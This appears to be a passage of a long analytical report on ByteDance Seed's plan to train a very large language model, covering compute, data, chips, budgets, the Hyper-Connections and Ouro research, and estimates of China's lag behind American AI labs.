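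But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same LessWrong thread that Mythos and Fable, the two models whose estimated size ByteDance wants to match or pass, could have used more than 10^26 FLOPs. Equal computation also doesn't guarantee equal ability. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

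Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A shortage of chips could therefore leave ByteDance behind even if it matched the size of Anthropic's final runs, because it would have run fewer experiments beforehand.

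### Data

In the December talk, Seed's Zhu Wenjia said that leading American labs may pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use, and that at least half of this is synthetic. The figure is uncertain. 邓 and 张 report it as industry speculation, while Yicai Global attributes it to Seed's own estimates. Training the model in the example on 200 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^26 operations and 347 days on the same 30,000 chips.

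Zhu also said very large training runs make sense only with much more high-quality data. The mixture-of-experts design is part of the reason. If the router sends each token to 3% of the experts, the average expert trains on 1.5 trillion of the 50 trillion tokens. Adding experts without adding text would leave each expert with even fewer tokens.

Zhu says making 100 trillion usable synthetic tokens may take about ten times that amount, but outlets report his claim differently. In Yicai Global's version, a lab has to generate around 1,000 trillion tokens because only some of the output is good enough to train on. 邓 and 张 write of "1000T" of inference resources, which could also include the tokens a model uses to read source documents, reason and check its work. A better model would reduce the extra tokens more if they are mostly rejected text than if they are mostly used for reading and checking.

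Either way, the work takes a lot of compute. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 30 billion active parameters would need 6 × 10^25 operations to generate 1,000 trillion tokens, two-thirds of the compute used by the training run in the example. A model with 300 billion active parameters would need 6 × 10^26, nearly seven times the compute of that run.

ByteDance does have the infrastructure to generate text on this scale. Its AI services were already handling more than 30 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, according to analysts cited in *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* (Zhang and Xing, 2025). At that rate, 1,000 trillion tokens is about 33 days of traffic. This comparison somewhat overstates how much text ByteDance can generate, because such traffic counts normally include the text users send in, which a model can process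 much faster than it can write. The H20 is also better suited to generating text than to training, because generation depends heavily on how fast a chip can read parameters from memory, and the H20 has fast memory for a chip with such a slow processor.

The no-distillation rule could affect pre-training here. A lab without such a rule could have Kimi K3 or another strong open-weight model write its 100 trillion tokens. Seed has to use its own models, which are weaker at coding, or pay people to write them. The handicap is smaller when a model only rewrites existing documents more clearly, since most of the content comes from the documents. It is larger for worked solutions to hard problems, where the model has to supply the reasoning.

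Seed is building its own systems to collect and filter text, and is also buying data. Zhu presented this as a way to gain experience constructing data, which fits the broader argument against distillation. But money and staff time can't fully replace a better model for generating data, so Seed may have to alternate between improving its models and improving its data.

### Chips

ByteDance's supply of advanced chips is much less certain than its ability to pay for them. In December 2025, Zhang and Xing, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the company planned a test order of 20,000 H200s at around $20,000 each. Moon (2026) reported in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* that ByteDance had received 10,000 by August 2026. Those chips alone would need about 260 days for the example run, even if they did nothing else.

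ByteDance also spends billions of dollars leasing data centres abroad, where it can legally use Nvidia's most advanced hardware to train models and serve customers outside China. It may be training the large model there, though the location and the chips used are unclear. Counts of the chips ByteDance has imported could therefore greatly understate what Seed can use.

ByteDance's main Chinese chip suppliers have been Huawei and Cambricon. In June 2026 it was negotiating with a third, Iluvatar CoreX, according to ServerNews' *ByteDance ведёт переговоры о покупке китайских ИИ-ускорителей Iluvatar CoreX и Baidu* (2026). It planned to buy at least 50,000 chips, according to Chen's *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (2026). These are inference chips, meant for running finished models. They would not train the new model, but ByteDance could use them to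 serve Doubao's users or generate synthetic data, freeing faster chips for training.

*ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company is also developing its own chip and that Qualcomm is helping it secure manufacturing capacity. In early December, TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reported that the three companies were moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. These changes come too late for a training run that began in August, but they could matter for the next one.

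Seed-OSS is ByteDance's best evidence that it can train on Chinese hardware. Zhu said the company had done all the pre-training on domestic chips and would use them for larger models later. ByteDance trained the 36-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens, which by the same rule takes about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. But the example run would take about 35 times as many. Seed-OSS also isn't a mixture-of-experts model, so training it didn't test the heavy traffic between chips that experts create.

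Hardware failures also become a bigger problem at this scale. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 30,000 has a failure about every 90 minutes. Each time, the training software has to detect the failure, replace the chip and resume from a recent saved copy of the model, which contains trillions of parameters. ByteDance has worked on this since at least MegaScale, and Zhu said stability was one of the things that must improve for the next model.

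### Money

At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the 87-day run would cost about $125 million. That is about half a percent of ByteDance's original capital budget for 2026, which was 160 billion yuan ($23 billion), according to Zhang and Xing. The budget included 85 billion yuan for AI processors, and buying 30,000 H200s at $20,000 each would use about 5% of that. ByteDance could easily afford the chips in the example if both governments allowed the purchase.

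ByteDance's spending plans have since grown. In May 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported an increase that would bring the budget to at least 200 billion yuan (roughly $29 billion) if it started from 160 billion, with a larger share for domestic chips. The same month, according to 邓 and 张, Bloomberg reported that management was considering $70 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2027. The two reports are compatible because the first gives only a minimum, but they describe very different levels of ambition. Management was only considering the larger figure, so it is weaker evidence of what ByteDance will spend.

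This money has to cover data centres and the chips that serve hundreds of millions of Doubao users, so most of it will not go into one model. Serving those users takes computing power that Seed's researchers could otherwise use, so the size of the capital budget is a poor measure of how much computation the researchers get.

Zhu said ByteDance had decided not to invest in any other general-purpose model company so it could concentrate its limited resources. Alibaba, by contrast, bought a large stake in Moonshot in 2024. The cash this saves ByteDance is probably small next to its chip budget. The decision matters more as a commitment, because ByteDance has no stake in a rival to fall back on if Seed's large model disappoints.

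### Organisation and closed models

Seed has been a separate unit since its founding. Its head reports to ByteDance's top management, and its staff have their own incentive shares, named after Doubao. In early 2025 it created Seed Edge, a long-term research unit exempt from performance reviews and the quarterly goals common at technology companies. Zhu said the aim was to protect long-term exploration. 邓 and 张 credit the unit with several influential results, including the Ouro models.

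A 10-trillion-parameter run needs a different kind of organisation because hundreds of people have to agree on one design and keep to a schedule. TechNode reported that Seed created four departments within its foundation-model team in August. One handles pre-training data, and another, Horizon RL, presumably handles reinforcement learning. The other two divide post-training between consumer chat and work products, including agents. Giving pre-training data its own department fits Zhu's account of data as a bottleneck. Splitting post-training should make it easier to improve coding and agents without disrupting how Doubao converses, though it could leave two teams competing for the same base model.

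ByteDance will probably keep the large model closed, as it has kept nearly all its language models. That would let the company earn money from every use and keep rivals from getting the output probabilities that make distillation more effective. ByteDance would also give up the improvements that outside engineers make to open models, but this loss would be smaller than usual because few outsiders could run the model. Even at one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill the memory of more than 100 H20s.

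Seed is much more open with its methods. It publishes papers, small models and software, so outsiders can judge at least some of its research.

### Hyper-Connections

In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads a vector and adds its output to it:

$$h' = h + T(h)$$

Here $h$ is the vector for one token and $T$ is the layer. This "residual connection" lets the training signal pass through many layers without fading. Developers also rescale the vector, either before or after each layer. Rescaling before each layer protects the training signal but can leave the deeper layers with nearly identical inputs, so they contribute little. Rescaling afterward reduces that problem but weakens the signal.

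Defa Zhu, Hongzhi Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, proposed letting the model learn the connections. It keeps $n$ copies of the vector, called streams. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of them, and its output goes back to each stream in a learned amount:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i h_i, \qquad h'_j = b_j\,T(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{ij} h_i$$

The weights $a_i$ set how much the layer reads from each stream, $b_j$ set how much of its output each stream receives, and $r_{ij}$ set how the streams mix. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary connection. In the stronger version, the model also adjusts the weights for each token. $T$, which requires the most computation, still runs only once per layer, so the extra computation is negligible.

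The ByteDance team tested this on a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, trained on 500 billion tokens. With four streams, the model learned 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary version and scored 6 points higher on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Gains were smaller on a 1-billion-parameter model without a mixture of experts, where four streams raised the average test score from 62.5% to 63.8%. The score was 62.3% with one stream, and it dropped to 62.8% when the team went from four streams to eight.

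If the 1.8-fold speed-up held for the example run, it would shorten the run from 87 days to 48, the same effect as giving ByteDance 24,000 more chips. That would matter a lot to a company that cannot buy chips freely. But the example model has about 230 times as many active parameters as the model in the experiment, and improvements found on small models often shrink or disappear on large ones.

In deep networks, unconstrained mixing can also let some streams dominate or collapse, as *Resource-efficient Semantic Coding Schemes with Manifold-constrained Hyper-connections* (2026) explains. If mixing enlarged a signal by 10% at every layer, 100 layers would multiply it by almost 14,000. DeepSeek's variant, mHC, requires the mixing weights to be non-negative and each row and column of the weight matrix to sum to one. Mixing then produces weighted averages of the streams, so it can't make them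 grow on its own.

If Seed uses mHC in its own large model, it will be using another lab's improved version of its own invention. The no-distillation rule allows this because a published design is not a model's output.

### Ouro

Rui-Jie Zhu, Zixuan Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, describe Ouro, the looped model that ByteDance Seed built with several universities. On each pass, a token's vector goes through the same stack of layers:

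$$h^{(t)} = M\!\left(h^{(t-1)}\right)$$

$M$ is the whole stack and $t$ counts the passes. The smaller model has 24 layers and makes up to four passes, so it can do the work of 96 layers while storing 24. After each pass, a small component called an exit gate estimates whether to stop. The training loss is

$$L = \sum_{t} p_t L^{(t)} - \beta H(p)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of stopping after pass $t$ and $L^{(t)}$ is the prediction loss at that point. $H(p)$ is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is high when they are spread out, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Without this term, the gate learned to use every pass for every token, because the last pass got the most practice and kept improving.

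The researchers trained models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens and compared them with the Qwen3 base models, which Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
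| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 48.6 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |

These results are impressive for such small models, but the small size saves memory rather than computation. Four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 5.6 billion, which is more than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 needs. Much of the mathematics performance may also come from the training data. Ouro's last stage of base training included many worked questions and answers, and adding synthetic instruction data to Seed-OSS raised its score on a similar test by 20 points.

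Separate controlled experiments give better evidence about what looping does. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped ones were much better at combining facts over several steps. Looping therefore can't replace a very large model for tasks that need rare knowledge. Zhu Wenjia gave a similar reason for scaling up, saying that small models handle routine tasks well but reach a limit on unusual ones, according to Yicai Global.

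During training with eight passes, Ouro's loss jumped and oscillated, so the researchers reduced the number to four. Reinforcement learning then failed to improve the fine-tuned models. One reason was that the fast software for generating answers requires every token to take the same path, while Ouro can stop early on some tokens. Fixing the number of passes avoided that problem but still brought no gain, perhaps because models this small had little left to learn. A weakness in reinforcement learning would matter to any current lab, but the experiments don't show whether it would persist in a larger model.

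The researchers also made the 2.6-billion-parameter version by duplicating the smaller model's layers partway through pre-training, so Seed has some experience enlarging a model during training.

Ouro is less independent than its architecture suggests. The researchers made the "Thinking" versions by fine-tuning the models on 8.3 million public examples. The 3.5 million mathematics examples came from OpenThoughts, with answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and from AceReason, an Nvidia dataset with answers from DeepSeek's R1.

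Here, Seed researchers distilled rivals' models and described it openly in their own paper. This may not have broken any rule at the time, because Luo Yihang reported that the explicit ban on distilling open-weight models came only after July 2026, and Ouro was a small academic collaboration. Even so, the claim that "Seed does not distil" was never true of all its published research.

### How much of the plan is original

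Looped models predate Ouro. The Universal Transformer reused its layers in 2018, and *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) tested a four-layer model looped up to 12 times. Ouro's main contribution was to make the idea work with trillions of tokens and a learned stopping point. Other researchers have since used the released models. For example, *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) uses them to study how looping affects the use of software tools.

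There is no evidence that Seed will loop its large model. Four passes for every token would quadruple the compute for the example run, from 9 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^26 operations. A looped model with far fewer parameters would be a more unusual bet, and perhaps a better fit for a company short of advanced chips, but the reported plan calls for 10 trillion parameters.

That plan largely follows OpenAI's and Anthropic's approach of training a larger base model on more data, much of it synthetic, and then applying reinforcement learning. Zhu cited the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that exploit more computing power win in the long run. Seed's own inventions mostly get more out of each chip. They could decide whether the plan works, but the model would be independent more in its training data than in its basic approach.

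Results from American labs are also a reason for caution about size. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3, with a pre-training loss of 0.876 against 0.902. But GPT-4.5 scored only 137 on Anthropic's combined index of ability, while o3 scored 149, according to the figures 机器之心 reproduces. o3 scored higher because of heavy reinforcement learning.

Seed has some of what it needs for that stage. In 2024 it released VeRL, now one of the main open-source frameworks for reinforcement learning on language models. Seed still has to produce the practice tasks and a reliable way to score the model's answers. Without them, a 10-trillion-parameter base model could end up performing worse than a much smaller rival.

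## Is China's lag behind Silicon Valley now measured in weeks?

On a few tests, the best Chinese language models have come within weeks of the best American ones, or passed them. Broader measurements put the lag at between two and eight months. ByteDance seems to be further behind than the best Chinese labs, and its managers have said publicly that it trails.

The Italian daily Domani reportedly claimed that the lag had fallen to weeks. It is unclear what evidence the paper gave, or whether it meant ByteDance or China as a whole. The public summary of one of its subscriber-only articles, *Xi e il tycoon obbligati ad allearsi. Altrimenti l’Ia potrà deflagrare*, describes how US–Chinese competition is spreading from technology to rules and institutions, but gives no figure for the lag.

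Other Italian coverage was less dramatic. On 10 July 2026, six days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, Zazoom's *Vantaggio ridotto a sei mesi* (2026) relayed a report in the newspaper il Giornale that the American lead was six months. In April, Santelli (2026) had reported that Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, described the lead as "almost erased". Santelli added that others had made the same claim before, often in a somewhat careless and alarmist way. OODA Loop's excerpt from the *Financial Times* report on ByteDance's large model says only that Chinese companies "continue to narrow the gap".

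### How to measure a capability lag

The usual method is to choose a score on some test, find the first American and the first Chinese model to reach it, and subtract the dates:

$$L(s) = t_{\text{China}}(s) - t_{\text{US}}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the score, $t(s)$ is the date a country's developers first reached it, and $L(s)$ is the lag. A negative lag means the Chinese model reached the score first.

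OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two early reasoning models, are a good example because their dates and scores are well documented. OpenAI published results for o1 on 12 September 2024 but released only a weaker version, o1-preview. It released the full model on 5 December. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, scoring 79.8% on AIME 2024 (mathematics) and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond (science).

| Test and threshold | What counts as reaching it | First American result | Lag to R1 |
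|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 74% | A published score | o1, 12 September 2024 (74.4%) | 130 days |
| AIME 2024, 74% | A model the public can use | o1, 5 December 2024 (78%) | 46 days |
| GPQA Diamond, 70% | A model the public can use | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 (73.3%) | 130 days |

Among public models, DeepSeek was six and a half weeks behind in mathematics and more than four months behind in science. Including a model that OpenAI had tested but not released nearly tripled the lag in mathematics. All of these scores came from the developers themselves.

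The size of the lag also depends on the date. It grows by a day every day between Chinese releases, and a strong new model can then cut it by months at once. An estimate of six months on 10 July and a much shorter one a week later could therefore both be correct.

The lag can shrink while the difference in ability grows. Suppose American models gain 5 points a month on some index and Chinese models are eight months behind, a gap of 40 points. If American progress doubles to 10 points a month while the lag falls to six months, the gap grows to 60 points. The same models could therefore support both the claim that China is catching up and the claim that the gap is widening.

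### Fifteen days between Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The most obvious basis for a lag of weeks is that K3 came out on 16 July 2026, 15 days after Fable 5 became publicly available.

Subtracting these dates gives a lag only if K3 reached the level of Fable 5 and no American model had reached it earlier. Otherwise the result mostly reflects when the companies chose to launch. If Moonshot had released the same model on 30 June, the subtraction would have put China a day ahead. Which date counts as the launch is also somewhat arbitrary. Digitalic's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Moonshot had promised to publish the parameters on 27 July, and using that date would make the lag 26 days instead of 15.

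Whether K3 matched Fable 5 depends on the test. K3 beat Fable 5 in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and applications), so China was ahead in that area. For overall performance, Sky TG24's *Kimi K3, startup cinese lancia il più grande modello AI open source* (2026) cited specialist sites that compared K3 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which are both older than Fable 5.

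That comparison gives a better estimate. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April 2026, and Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May. If K3 really was level with both, its lag was about 12 weeks, measured from GPT-5.5, the first American model at that level. If it matched only Opus 4.8, the lag was 46 to 76 days, or about 7 to 11 weeks. Either lag could fairly be called "weeks", but most readers would take the word to mean two or three.

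The distillation allegation against K3 does not affect this calculation, which measures only when a model reached a given level.

### Models the public cannot use

American labs had stronger models that they did not sell to everyone. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding security flaws. K3 followed 100 days later. If K3 hadn't matched Mythos Preview by July, the lag against restricted models was at least 100 days and still growing.

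US restrictions can also make China appear to catch up when it hasn't. The Punto Informatico headline *Gli USA limitano Mythos 5 e GPT-5.6, la Cina riduce il gap* pairs American limits on two leading models with China's progress. If the United States delays a public release by three months, the lag between public models can shrink by as much as three months even if no Chinese model improves.

Someone choosing a model to use should compare public releases, but a government worried about cyberattacks would care more about the restricted models. A fair comparison would also include Chinese labs' unreleased models. Almost nothing about those is public, so adding only the American ones exaggerates the lag.

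ByteDance's plan could also make comparisons of public releases misleading. Bada noted in August that the company was aiming for a tier that Anthropic did not offer commercially. If ByteDance matched Mythos 5 and put its model on general sale before Anthropic did the same with Mythos 5, such a comparison would show ByteDance in the lead, even though Anthropic had reached that level much earlier.

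### Estimates from broad sets of tests

One test can mislead, so several organisations combine many. Epoch AI, an American research institute, fits a single scale of ability to the results of dozens of benchmarks:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $a_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If $a_b$ is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%. The fit lets Epoch compare models evaluated on different benchmarks, provided the benchmarks overlap enough.

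In *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023*, published in January 2026, Epoch found that the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. Every model that advanced the frontier in that period was American. The scale depends partly on scores that other organisations reported, and the analysis predates K3 by half a year. Still, it covers many releases over three years, so one well-chosen test or launch date can't change the result much.

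The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs the tests itself. In September 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. In spring 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and judged it to be about eight months behind the frontier, close to the level of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

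DeepSeek estimated in its technical report that V4 trailed the leading models by about three to six months. The two estimates for the same model differ by at least two months. A developer can choose tests that suit its model, and adjust the prompts and the time allowed for reasoning. Questions from public tests may also have leaked into the training data. CAISI included tests with unpublished questions, which guards against such leaks.

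CAISI has a stake in the results, though. When it published the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. Its choice of subjects also matters, because one of them is cybersecurity, where it had already found DeepSeek unusually weak.

Lags are shorter on the Intelligence Index, an average of results from a fixed set of tests run by Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking company. In February 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5 became the first open-weight model to score 50 on version 4 of the index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had already reached about that score, which implies a lag of two months. The company occasionally changes the tests, and scores from different versions are not comparable.

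| Models compared | Who ran the tests | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Leading Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | Many organisations, combined by Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
| Zhipu's GLM-5, February 2026 | Artificial Analysis | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |
| Moonshot's K3, July 2026 | Specialist sites cited by Sky TG24 | about 7 to 12 weeks |

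The estimates for GLM-5 and K3 are the shortest, and each is based on the release of a single model that did well. DeepSeek V4, released between the two, had a longer lag even by DeepSeek's own account. The K3 figures also rest on a loose comparison rather than a published score. They suggest that the best Chinese lab may have been two or three months behind in July, which would be less than Epoch's minimum of four months, but they are too weak to show that the lag has settled at that level.

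Quartz reported that in two weeks of April 2026, three Chinese labs released coding tools that matched the best Western models on standard benchmarks. The labs offered them as free, open software, at lower prices than Western rivals. But Quartz also cautioned that the gap depends heavily on the test and how it is set up. For example, a coding benchmark might give each model one attempt, or let it run its program and fix the errors. A model that is poor at correcting itself can look competitive in the first setup and fall well behind in the second.

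After K3's release, a Bloomberg analysis still found the best American systems ahead on benchmarks, according to Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026). It also found that Chinese companies were deploying advanced models faster and winning customers around the world with lower prices. That may matter more commercially than a few months of capability, since many customers don't need the strongest model. But it isn't evidence about the lag, because a company can win customers with an older model by charging less.

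### ByteDance's position

The claim that China has nearly caught up has sometimes rested on ByteDance's own model. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points, or 2.7%, on Arena, where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, according to the AI Index figures in CryptoRank's *ByteDance’s Dola-Seed nearly erases Claude’s lead*. Dola is the name ByteDance uses abroad for its Doubao assistant.

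Arena's ratings work much like those in chess. A lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected share of the votes of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

which is about 56% for 39 points. Voters would thus have preferred ByteDance's answer nearly half the time. The 2.7% means very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut it to about 1.6% without changing a single vote.

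A small lead in votes can also correspond to a fairly long lag in time. The two figures imply a rating of roughly 1,450 for ByteDance's model, which came out in mid-February 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had entered the same leaderboard at 1,501 about three months earlier, in November 2025. Arena recalculates its ratings as votes come in, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that ByteDance was still at least three months behind when it had supposedly almost caught up.

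Most Arena voters ask ordinary questions, which several models may answer well. Long programming tasks separate models more clearly, and by late July Seed ranked much lower in coding. Index.vn's *Former ByteDance engineer says China’s AI industry remains far behind the US* reports a similar argument from Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer who is now an assistant professor at Peking University. Zhang said on the podcast *Into Asia* that models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba may do well on benchmarks without being as effective in real use. He thought China might even be falling further behind. This is one researcher's opinion, but he has worked inside a large Chinese lab.

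ByteDance's leaders have been similarly blunt about trailing the leading labs. At a company-wide meeting on 6 August, three weeks after K3's release, chief executive Liang Rubo said the gap between ByteDance's large language models and the leading overseas ones had widened somewhat, according to 胡说成理. In December, Seed's Zhu Wenjia said there was still a fairly clear gap with labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 邓 and 张. 钛媒体 reported that Zhu described ByteDance as "not running at the very front" and attributed the gap to the American labs' head start, engineering experience and resources.

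Companies seldom volunteer that they are losing ground, so these statements deserve considerable weight. But both men had an interest in describing a large gap, because it helps justify the patience Liang was asking of employees and the costly long-term plan Zhu was explaining. Neither man gave a figure in months or named a test.

Release dates provide a rough check on the lag. ByteDance's latest major language model, Doubao 2.1, came out in June 2026, before Fable 5's general release. Unless Doubao 2.1 was already as good as Fable 5, which Zhu's remarks make very unlikely, ByteDance's public models were at least 159 days (more than five months) behind by 7 December.

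The very large model could match Fable 5, but probably not soon. If ByteDance released it on 1 March 2027 and it did so, the lag would be 243 days, or eight months. To bring the lag down to weeks, it would have to match models that American labs released in early 2027. Even if its scores are disappointing, training it should give Seed some of the engineering experience that Zhu said Seed lacked.

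Liang's statement is consistent with the evidence that China's best models were catching up, because ByteDance did not make K3. The national lag is measured from whichever Chinese lab is ahead. In 2026 that was Zhipu, DeepSeek or Moonshot at various points, depending on the test, so ByteDance could fall behind while the country's best result improved.

### Video generation

ByteDance has been at or near the front in video generation. Its Seedance 1.0 led Artificial Analysis's text-to-video and image-to-video rankings in June 2025, ahead of Google's Veo 3. These rankings also depend on people choosing between two results. CryptoRank reports that ByteDance offered the widely praised Seedance 2.0 to business customers in more than 100 countries, though not in the United States, and added safeguards after copyright disputes, including one with Disney.

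Seedance's success suggests that ByteDance's trouble with language models doesn't come from a general lack of talent or money. Seedance 2.0 is far smaller than a leading language model, so a shortage of advanced chips probably hurts less. People can also judge a video clip in seconds, whereas checking a large program may take hours and require an expert. ByteDance runs two of the world's largest short-video services, TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and knows a lot about what viewers like. It hasn't disclosed how much of their video it uses for training.

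American competition in video was also weaker. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut down Sora, which had helped start the race, to concentrate on other products. In April, another Chinese model, Alibaba's HappyHorse, displaced Seedance 2.0 at the top of Artificial Analysis's video rankings.
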